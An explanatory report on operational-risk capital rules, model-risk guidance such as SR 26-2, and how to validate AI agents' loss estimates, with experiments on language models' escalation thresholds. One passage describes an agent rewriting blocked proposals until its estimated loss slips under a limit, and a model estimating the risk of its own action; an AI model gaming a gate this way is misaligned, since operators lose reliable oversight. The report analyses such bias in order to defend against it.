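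The largest US banks still use the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), but it seldom determines how much capital they must hold. They calculate their capital requirement twice, once with a standardized method and once with their own models, and must meet the higher one. The standardized method usually gives the higher figure, and it has no separate charge for operational risk.

On March 19, 2026, US regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation and set operational-risk capital by business volume (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to go ahead. The dissenter, Michael Barr, counted "over 20 material downward deviations" from the Basel standard across the whole package of capital proposals (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*,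 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

### Modelled losses and actual ones

The Committee's 2016 notice says that modelled capital varied too much between banks but gives no figures. *Just scrap operational risk*, an opinion piece in GlobalCapital, says that most banks' figures were quite close because all of them were guessing under the same rules. Both accounts could be right about different banks or years. Even if the figures were close, that would be weak evidence that they were accurate, because banks that borrow each other's loss data and methods tend to share errors.

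The change in capital requirements under a common formula gives a rough idea of how far the old figures were from a single standard. *Basel III heralds 41% op risk jump for EU banks* cites European Banking Authority data showing operational-risk requirements for EU banks rising by 40.5% from their end-2020 level, and by almost 88% for globally important banks that did not use the AMA. US regulators expect the formula to require substantially less than banks' AMA models do. These figures don't isolate the models' errors, because many EU banks were moving from older formulas that had their own faults.

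The big test of the models was the fines and settlements that followed the 2008 financial crisis. GlobalCapital's writer calls the modelled figures "totally inadequate" compared with them and gives the example of Bank of America, which bought the mortgage lender Countrywide for $2.5 billion and then paid far more in fines and settlements. Banks had made hundreds of similar purchases without such losses, so a model fitted to past acquisitions would have given little warning.

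According to the same piece, a past loss can direct attention to the wrong bank. After BNP Paribas paid a multibillion-dollar fine over business that included Sudan, it presumably became one of the more careful banks about Sudanese customers. A formula based on each bank's own losses would raise the capital requirement for BNP Paribas but not for a competitor that was now more likely to make the same mistake.

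The best available numbers come from a June comment letter to regulators, in which the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other US business groups compared operational losses with revenue at eight of the nine largest US banks.

| | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Operational losses in 2008, the worst year | 15.5% |
| Capital required by the proposed formula | 15.9% |
| Extra capital required by stress tests | 5.0% |
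| Total capital required | 20.9% |

The 2008 figure includes legal settlements that banks paid over many later years, because ORX dates a loss by the event that caused it. The groups conclude that the proposed requirement is too high. They have an interest in lower capital, and their comparison is weaker than it looks because ORX's data go back only to the early 2000s. 2008 is therefore the worst of about 25 years, whereas the AMA was supposed to cover all but the worst year in 1,000. With heavy tails, the gap between 20.9% and 15.5% leaves little margin for worse losses in the other 975 years.

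By 2026, US banks' models were producing higher figures than the proposed formula, which itself gives a figure slightly above the losses of 2008, the worst year on record. If GlobalCapital's account of the earlier figures is right, this is probably because the settlements entered the loss data and raised the estimates after the losses had occurred.

### A limit and a new model at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office had a reason to want a lower risk estimate, because it held a large portfolio of credit derivatives and was running up against its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Early that year the bank changed the portfolio's VaR model, and measured VaR fell sharply although the positions were the same. The trades went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the investigation by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

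People disagree about JP Morgan's motive for adopting its new risk model. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), a hostile blog post, reports that the bank gave the impression that the problem was an innocent bug. Its author believed the bank knew the model would let its London unit take bigger risks. The trade site Risk.net, in *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, reported that measures of trading capital were central to efforts to give the traders more freedom and reduce the capital they needed.

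A binding limit can bias an estimate even if everybody acts in good faith. In an invented example, a unit's true VaR is $100 million and its limit is $95 million. Every available model is unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $20 million. A single model has about a 40% chance of putting the unit under its limit. If the unit can replace any model that shows a breach, and tries up to four models with independent errors, the chance rises to about 87%. Each replacement may be technically justified, but the final estimate is biased low because nobody looks for a new model when the current estimate is under the limit.

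JPMorgan returned to the old model in May 2012, after the losses became public. Four months later it revised the model again, which lowered the whole bank's VaR by 20%, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate findings.

The model change was only one of several failures. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the traders had also "ignored limits on risk-taking" and hidden losses. The subcommittee also found that the unit had no concentration limits, which restrict the size of a position regardless of its modeled risk, so a new VaR model couldn't have loosened them.

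This was a market-risk model, which estimates losses from price movements over short periods. A bank can compare such a model's estimates with its actual gains and losses every trading day, so the error became apparent within months. Operational-risk models get no such check, so an estimate of the 99.9% annual loss that is ten times too low might go unnoticed for a whole career.

### The formula that replaced the models

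The 2017 formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's volume of business. The indicator is the sum of three components, each averaged over three years: interest, leasing and dividend income; income or expenses from services; and gains or losses on trading and other financial activity. The formula then has four steps.

1. The business indicator component (BIC) is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion, and 18% of anything above that.
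2. The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years.
3. The internal loss multiplier (ILM) compares the two:

   ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

4. The capital requirement is BIC × ILM.

A hypothetical bank has a business indicator of €5 billion and average losses of €48 million a year. Its business indicator component (BIC) is €120 million plus €600 million, or €720 million. Its loss component (LC) is 15 × €48 million, also €720 million. Because the two are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the bank holds €720 million in capital.

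If the bank then pays a €1 billion settlement, its ten-year average rises by €100 million to €148 million, its LC rises to €2.22 billion, and the multiplier becomes 1.43. The bank must hold about €1.03 billion, an increase of 43%. The increase lasts ten years, until the settlement drops out of the average, whether or not the bank has become safer. If the bank had no losses for ten years, it would still have to hold about €390 million.

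Peters and colleagues found unstable capital when they simulated the 2016 draft, which gave extra weight to large losses. Under that draft, the same settlement would have raised the invented bank's capital by 81%, assuming its ordinary losses are all below €10 million. The final version is therefore much steadier, partly because it responds less to losses.

Two of the banks that Peters and colleagues simulated illustrate the drawback of responding less. Both have a business indicator of €2 billion and lose money about equally often, but one has a heavier-tailed distribution of large losses. The first two rows come from Peters and colleagues, and the last two from applying the 2017 formula to the banks' average losses.

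| € million | Lighter tail | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 136 | 181 |
| True 99.9% annual loss | 1,841 | 5,457 |
| Capital with the loss multiplier | about 516 | about 563 |
| Capital with the multiplier fixed at 1 | 270 | 270 |

The true 99.9% loss almost triples while required capital rises by about 9%, because the formula uses average losses, which the change in the tail barely affects. These simulated banks lose an unusually large share of their income, so the shortfall in the table is larger than it would be for a typical bank.

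The last row now matters most. *Banks detect daylight between EC and EBA on op risk capital* explains that national regulators may fix the multiplier at 1, which removes a bank's own losses from the calculation. The EU and the UK have done so. US regulators propose to omit the multiplier, after banks criticized it as a poor predictor of future losses, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. The invented bank's €1 billion settlement would not change its requirement under any of the three regimes.

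Research by Federal Reserve staff weakens the banks' criticism. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found in 2023 that past operational losses help predict future ones, even after allowing for many of a bank's financial characteristics. The number of past losses was a better predictor than their size, probably because it is more stable. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) cites this work and points out that a volume measure misses the difference between two payment processors with the same income when one runs on ageing systems with unresolved audit findings and the other has recently tested its controls. The board wants regulators to collect evidence about such conditions without letting banks use it to lower their capital requirements.

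US regulators propose to account for loss history by line of business. They found lower past losses in investment management and some related services, so they would count only 30% of the income and expenses from those activities. Even with that reduction, the proposed formula would give the largest US banks about $927 billion of operational-risk-weighted assets, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). At the basic 8% requirement, that is about $74 billion of capital.

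### Whether better modelling could have saved the AMA

Peters and colleagues proposed standardizing how banks carried out the AMA to make its results more comparable. They object that a single formula treats every bank as if its losses came from the same population, whatever its business or country. They also trace the formula to a 2014 proposal that the Committee built with a loss distribution model. The Committee fitted four severity distributions to data from many banks, estimated each bank's 99.9% loss with the single-loss approximation, and then looked for accounting figures that predicted those estimates. A bank that uses the formula doesn't need a model, but much of the uncertainty in the Committee's model remains in the formula's coefficients.

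Buczak thinks standardization would not have been enough, because the spread of results came from a framework that was inconsistent from the start. Buczak's simulations confirm the earlier point that the 99.9% figure depends on a single loss too rare for any bank to estimate reliably.

Buczak adds that the result depends on how many small losses a bank records. The invented cell from the simulation studies had 25 losses a year above $10,000, an α of 1.1 and a 99.9% loss of about $100 million. Suppose the bank starts recording losses down to $1,000 and finds another 475 a year, with a geometric mean of about $1,650. If the modeller fits one Pareto curve to all 500, the estimate of α rises to about 1.57 and the 99.9% loss falls to about $4 million, although the large losses have not changed. A competent modeller would notice the poor fit and use separate curves for small and large losses, but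 would usually have to choose the dividing point by judgement, because the data rarely determine it.

Buczak's argument against the 99.9% standard is convincing. Banks that followed identical instructions would have agreed more closely, but they would still have been extrapolating far beyond their records. The argument is weaker against models used for more modest purposes, such as comparing the common losses in two departments.

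In *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, Hinchliffe accepts that banks' failings contributed to the AMA's end but argues that significant regulatory failures undermined it too. Regulators also never recalibrated the formulas for the simpler approaches after 2004, which Peters and colleagues call a huge mistake. In 2014 the Committee found that capital requirements under these formulas had stayed level or fallen during and after the crisis, even as operational losses became more frequent and more severe. Because the formulas used gross income, a bank whose income fell in the crisis could hold less capital just as its legal troubles began.

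Hinchliffe also warned that a badly calibrated replacement could encourage the largest banks to take more risk and spend less on managing it. American Banker's *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self discipline* raises a similar concern about the 2026 proposal, under which better risk management no longer lowers a bank's capital requirement.

Banks kept their models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that they would redeploy them for Pillar 2, the part of the Basel framework in which supervisors consider risks that the standard minimum misses. The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which supports abolishing the AMA, also expects banks to keep modelling operational risk for planning and stress tests. Estimates may well be less biased downward in this role, because a lower estimate no longer automatically reduces required capital. There is still some pressure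 to underestimate wherever a supervisor or manager uses the result to set a limit.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Operators of agents have the same shortage of data on large losses that banks had, and the same temptation to lower an estimate that blocks profitable business. If a gate blocks too many refunds, the refund team will ask someone to review the loss figures, but nobody will ask for a review if it allows too many. An agent can produce the same bias without human involvement by rewriting a blocked proposal and resubmitting it until the estimated loss falls below the limit.

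Connecting an agent to a new payment system closely resembles the Countrywide purchase, because the agent's previous loss record contains nothing about the new system's failures. A long, clean record may then make the agent's operator too confident.

The comparison with banks is weaker for testing, because an operator can make an agent repeat a task thousands of times on a copy of a database, while a bank can't rerun the 2008 crisis. This works well for common errors. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, the operator would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure, which is expensive but possible for a short task. Even then, the test covers only the conditions the testers thought to include.

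Many of the banks' largest losses were fines and settlements, which no bank could cap in advance. The operator of an AI agent can cap many of the agent's losses by limiting its permissions and accounts, although legal claims against the operator would remain uncapped.

Regulators eventually stopped trying to measure the tail and based capital requirements on business volume instead. They could do this because a capital requirement is one total for the whole bank. An operator could set aside a reserve for its agents in the same way, but its annual volume of business doesn't help determine whether a gate should allow a particular deletion.

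Loss records also go out of date faster for agents than for banks. The Basel formula uses ten years of losses, on the assumption that a bank changes slowly enough for the older ones to be informative. An operator that replaces its agent's language model every six months has at most six months of losses from the system it is running.

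## What model risk guidance asks for and whether it covers agents

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). (The gates, agents and dollar figures below are invented.)

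Under SR 11-7, banks kept an inventory of their models, validated them, and subjected them to "effective challenge". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that challengers need the skill to spot errors, a reason to look for them, and enough power to get them fixed. SR 11-7 defined a model broadly. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the definition as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates.

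On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible than the old and says it defines a model more narrowly. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't binding, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

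### How much checking a model needs

SR 26-2 ties the amount of checking to four things:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio.
- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that manages financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.
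- Materiality is exposure and purpose taken together. The more material the model, the more rigorous the oversight should be.

Measuring exposure by volume works badly when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose a gate prices 2,000 refunds a month, averaging $15 each. The total is only $30,000, so a large bank could reasonably call the gate immaterial. But if the agent has permission to refund an account of any size, one bad estimate could cost $2 million. A better measure is the most the agent could lose under its permissions. The guidance allows that measure but doesn't suggest it.

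A sound model can also carry high model risk if someone misuses it. For example, a severity curve fitted to losses from mistaken refunds might work very well for refunds but be useless for deletions, where losses have different causes and no natural limit.

### Three gates at the boundary

The 2026 definition covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

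The agencies don't discuss gates for AI agents, so the last column of this table is an inference from their definition.

| How the gate gets its loss figure | Example | Inside SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Any deletion from a live database counts as a $20 expected loss | Probably not, because looking up a number is a fixed rule |
| Fitted actuarial model | A Pareto curve fitted to past losses gives the mean | Probably yes, because it applies statistical theory to data |
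| Language model's own estimate | The gate asks a language model what the deletion could cost | No, because the model is generative AI |

A real gate may combine these types. If an actuary fitted a curve to get the $20 in the fixed table, the curve is probably a model even though the table isn't. If a language model reads the agent's request and picks a row from the table, the guidance covers neither the language model nor the table. Whether it covers a fitted model is also debatable, since a gate attached to an agent is arguably part of an agentic system. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) supports the narrower reading of the exclusion in a similar case, where a bank uses an AI agent to help validate a credit model. On that reading, the guidance excludes the agent but still covers the credit model.

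Whether the guidance covers a gate depends on the gate's technology, so it may cover one gate but not another that makes the same decision with the same money at stake. If a bank replaced its Pareto curve with a language model's guess, the guidance would no longer cover the estimate, even though the estimate would be harder to inspect.

### What examiners look at

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, gives examiners a framework for reviewing the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, taken from a recent executive order. The term covers ordinary language models and doesn't imply that a system outperforms people.

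Under the framework, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it has given the system and how much human oversight there is. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By these criteria, all three gates in the table would deserve close attention if they controlled deletions from a live database.

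Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether the action is reversible, how far it could affect customers, and which permissions the agent has. None of the listed factors is a probability of failure, so a bank can use the classification for rare losses, where nobody knows the probability. But the bank can't use it alone to decide whether a particular action is worth taking, because a reliable agent and an unreliable one with the same permissions could be in the same class.

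The framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, since its examiner may be using it.

British and Canadian guidance differs in scope. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to every model that informs a business decision, including AI. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, also covers AI explicitly and uses a model risk rating to set how intensively a bank reviews each model. Under either guideline, a language model that estimates a loss would probably count as a model if a bank acted on the estimate.

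### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes regulators for removing AI from the rulebook just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) similarly argues that the main US framework for governing models doesn't cover the agents now entering consumer finance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* questions whether a bank could produce an auditable list of the AI tools its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts.

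Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve defended the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), arguing that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that fast-moving technology may need a different approach. In the meantime, banks are to rely on their other risk-management practices. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators are signalling that AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have some tools they can use.

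In April, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as forthcoming. It also quoted the OCC as saying that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions".

The exclusion matters less than the critics suggest, because SR 26-2 isn't binding even where it applies, and under its footnote banks should choose suitable controls for whatever it leaves out. The critics are right that the result is uneven. A bank has twelve pages of advice on checking a Pareto curve, and none of it formally applies to a language model's estimate of the same loss. The November framework narrows this gap for banks the OCC supervises. But extending the old approach to agents wouldn't have solved the problem,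 because one of its main checks, comparing estimates with outcomes, works poorly for rare losses.

### Validating an agent's loss estimate

Any operator can use the checks, whether or not it is a bank. SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. These could be applied, for example, to the database merge from the start, which saved $40 against an expected loss of $26. Mixed-up customer records accounted for $6 of that loss, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $2 million wipe accounted for the other $20.

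Conceptual soundness concerns the design of the estimate, including its assumptions, data and underlying judgements. Suppose the engineers got 1 in 100,000 by multiplying a 1-in-1,000 chance that the agent deletes the live table by a 1-in-100 chance that the backup fails. A reviewer would want to know whether one fault could cause both, and whether the $2 million includes customers' losses or only the company's. If a language model simply answers "$26", there is no such design to examine. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models. Comparison is a weak check if the two models are closely related, since both may make the same mistakes.

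A vendor may also refuse to reveal its code or data, but the agencies still want the bank to understand how the vendor built the product and how well it performs. For a purchased gate, that means at least testing it on the operator's own actions.

Outcomes analysis compares estimates with what happened. One form is back-testing, which checks a model's past predictions against the record. Back-testing works well for the $6 estimate. In 500 merges, a 2% error rate would produce about 10 mix-ups and a 4% rate about 20, so an engineer would soon notice if the true rate were double the estimate.

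Monitoring continues after approval, because products, customers and data change. *Recursive Governance* points out that when a bank registers a credit scorecard, it can know the scorecard's inputs, calculations and outputs, whereas an agent may respond differently to identical prompts. An operator therefore needs to repeat the validation after any change to the language model, its instructions or its permissions. Some warning signs appear before any losses. If a gate allowed 80% of merges last month and allows 95% after an update, someone should find out why before the next wipe. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework mentions monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm.

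SR 26-2 also calls for assessing model risk in aggregate, since models may share data, assumptions or methods. This is especially relevant to agents, because ten gates that use the same language model may all underestimate the same kind of loss. But the OCC's November framework doesn't require a bank to add up its AI risk across uses.

### Why back-testing misses rare losses

The $20 in the merge estimate is much harder to test than the $6. Suppose the company has run 30,000 merges without a wipe. If the chance of a wipe is 1 in 100,000, the probability of such a clean record is about 74%. If the chance is 1 in 40,000, which would make the merge a bad idea, the probability is still about 47%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now put 61% on the lower one, so the clean record does little to validate the $20.

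The company would need roughly 900,000 merges to tell the two figures apart with about a 5% chance of error either way. By then it would have lost about nine databases if the lower figure were right, and about 22 if the higher one were.

Back-testing can also make a good estimate worse. The earlier $10 action with Pareto losses has a true expected loss of $11, so the agent should refuse it, but a typical record of 100 losses implies an expected loss of only about $6.20. A reviewer with such a record would conclude that the correct estimate was nearly 80% too high. The natural response is to recalibrate the estimate to match the record, and the gate would then allow the action. SR 26-2 suggests considering recalibration when results deviate persistently from expectations.

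The record is also incomplete because the gate collects outcomes only for the actions it allows. If it overestimates the loss from a class of refunds, it blocks them all and gets no evidence that they were safe. An operator can recover some of the missing outcomes by running blocked actions on a copy of the system, or by letting a small random share go ahead where the loss has a firm limit, such as one in fifty of the blocked refunds under $100.

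### What reviewers can test instead

Several of the things that determine a rare loss are much more common than the loss itself, and a reviewer can test those.

1. **The parts of the failure.** Testing a 1-in-100,000 wipe directly takes about 300,000 clean runs. Testing its two parts takes about 3,000 merges on a copy of the database, to show that the agent deletes the table less than once in 1,000, and about 300 attempts to restore a backup, to show that restoring fails less than once in 100. (Each result has 95% confidence, so both together have at least 90%.) Multiplying the two is only valid if the failures are independent. The restore tests should therefore start from the damage that the agent would leave, with the agent's own password, and not from a healthy system.

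2. **The break-even point.** The merge stops being worthwhile when the chance of a wipe reaches $34 / $2,000,000, or about 1 in 59,000. The reviewer then has to decide whether the evidence rules out 1 in 59,000, which is an easier question than whether 1 in 100,000 is exactly right. Here it probably doesn't, and the agent should ask a person.

3. **The cap.** Suppose the company keeps hourly copies in a separate account that the agent can't reach, so that a wipe costs at most $20,000. The break-even chance rises to about 1 in 590. The 3,000 clean test merges are now enough to approve the merge, even if nobody knows how often the ordinary backup fails. A reviewer can test the cap as well, by giving the agent's password to a colleague and asking that colleague to delete the hourly copies.

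4. **The response to known changes.** If the reviewer switches off the backups in a test system, the estimated loss should rise sharply. If it stays at $26, the estimate ignores the thing that matters most. This works for a language model as well as for a fitted curve, and it needs no loss records.

5. **Severe scenarios.** *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* contrasts ordinary validation, which asks whether a model is accurate on average, with stress testing, which asks what happens under severe conditions that haven't occurred recently. For the merge, a reviewer might suppose that every copy of the agent receives the same faulty instruction on the same night, and work out whether the company would survive.

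Scenarios only help with dangers that somebody has thought of, and the same work argues that analysts generally can't list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, also expects complexity to make it harder to test every scenario before deployment. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, it asks whether continuous monitoring and real-time circuit breakers could compensate. They could for small, repeated losses. If an agent starts issuing wrong refunds at ten times the usual rate, an automatic stop can end the problem after a few hundred dollars. But it can't prevent a single deletion that finishes before the stop is triggered, so irreversible actions need a cap or prior approval.

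### Who should own the estimate

A record of 100 losses is too short to determine the tail index of the $10 action. The action passes if the index is 1.3 and fails if it is 1.05, and an honest reviewer could defend either value. Whoever chooses the value can therefore in effect decide whether the action passes without falsifying anything.

A self-interested estimator has much less room to sway the verdict when losses are thin-tailed. If 500 merges give a mix-up rate of 2%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75% to 3.25%, which puts the expected cost of mix-ups between about $2 and $10. As long as the estimate for a wipe stays at $20, the merge passes at either end of that range, so shading the mix-up figure within it would not change the verdict.

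The team that wants an action approved shouldn't control the estimate of the action's loss. For example, JPMorgan changed its value-at-risk model in 2012 while a risk limit was constraining its trading, and the new model lowered measured risk on unchanged positions. The conflict of interest can be more direct with agents, because the same language model may propose an action, estimate its loss and get credit for finishing the task.

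SR 26-2 warns about misaligned incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective people with enough expertise, independence and standing to change the model. It also welcomes questions from business managers, particularly about unexpected results. Those questions are useful, but a refund manager will query a blocked refund much sooner than a wrongly approved one. Reviewing a random sample of blocked and approved refunds would correct for that.

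Giving the estimate to the risk department doesn't remove the bias, because a department that is blamed for losses but not for delays has a reason to choose a tail index of 1.05. It is better to set the curve, tail index and cap for each class of action before anyone proposes a specific action. The gate can then read facts such as the number of records affected and the age of the last backup directly from the database instead of relying on the agent's description. When someone changes the estimator, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same past actions and ask for an explanation of every action that only the new version allows.

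Some operators will want a second AI agent to do the reviewing. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* warns that comparing an AI-assisted review with a manual one overstates the agent's contribution, because the agent gets credit for improvements that came from digitized records and fixed tests. It may even get credit for repeating a discrepancy that those tests had already found. An operator should compare the agent's review with the fixed tests alone and count only the additional errors the agent finds. A person still needs the authority to act on those errors, including by lowering a limit or shutting the gate without the consent of the team whose actions the gate blocks.

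## Experiments on how language models judge risk and cost

Researchers have tested how well language models estimate what an action could cost and decide whether to take it, mostly with questions and gambles rather than live payments or databases. (Dollar examples without a named source are invented.)

### Acting or escalating when the odds are known

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models four sets of decisions with known outcomes: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. They used a fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save, as a check.

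Each model first made a prediction, usually with a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. Because the hint gave the odds of being right, the researchers could measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

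They hadn't mentioned costs at this stage, so no threshold was wrong. But each threshold implies a cost for an error, w, under the threshold formula given earlier, 1 − e/w. The last column shows that cost, assuming a review costs $4.

| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $8.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $21 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $27 |
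| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite cost |

Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that switched its refund agent from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing the instructions would in effect lower the cost it assigns to a wrong refund from $44 to $8.50.

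DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that an error costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
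| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

At its best, GPT-5-mini still got about one decision in eight wrong, although it had the odds and the costs and only needed to compare them.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on film ratings, which weren't in its training data. But when the hint was missing, its reasoning used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, in otherwise correct arithmetic. Without the hint, only 48% to 68% of its decisions at a cost ratio of 4 were right.

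### When the model also has to find the answer

Most agents are not given their odds in a hint. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on exam questions and had them state their confidence. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

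The models almost never abstained at any penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by 1 + λ, so a model that gets everything wrong scores between −0.91 and −0.99. For the last column, they ignored the model's own choice and applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

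| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Applying the rule from outside helped all ten models, but each would have done better by refusing every question, which scores 0. The rule can't correct a confidence of 91% from a model that is nearly always wrong. On graduate-level science questions, where the models knew more, nine of the ten had a positive average score across all penalties with the rule.

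Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a likely reason why models don't apply the rule themselves. The six models they tested, all from 2024 and including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reason about expected value but mostly didn't when they also had a problem to solve. In one setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models had no reason to answer. They refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions. When the researchers offered a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to solve, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

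Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped when errors carried a large penalty. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same steps into one long prompt gave no consistent gain. Even with separate prompts, all six models scored below zero at that penalty. At low stakes, separate prompts slightly lowered the average score.

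Models do take some account of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell, but reached a 50% abstention rate only when confidence was down to 38.6%. Together these results suggest that models have their own confidence threshold, which hardly changes with the loss an error would cause. If the model's probability is accurate enough, an operator can instead have ordinary software compare it with a threshold based on that loss.

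### Probabilities over one step and over fifty

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This implied accuracy was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. Averages can hide errors in individual situations. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but ranged from 38 points too low for loans to 27 points too high for toxic comments.

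Suppose a review costs $4, a wrong refund costs $16, and a refund agent overestimates its chance of being right by 27 percentage points. The agent should issue a refund without review only when that chance is at least 75%, but it will do so when the true chance is as low as 48%. At 48%, a refund without review costs $8.32 on average, about twice as much as the review.

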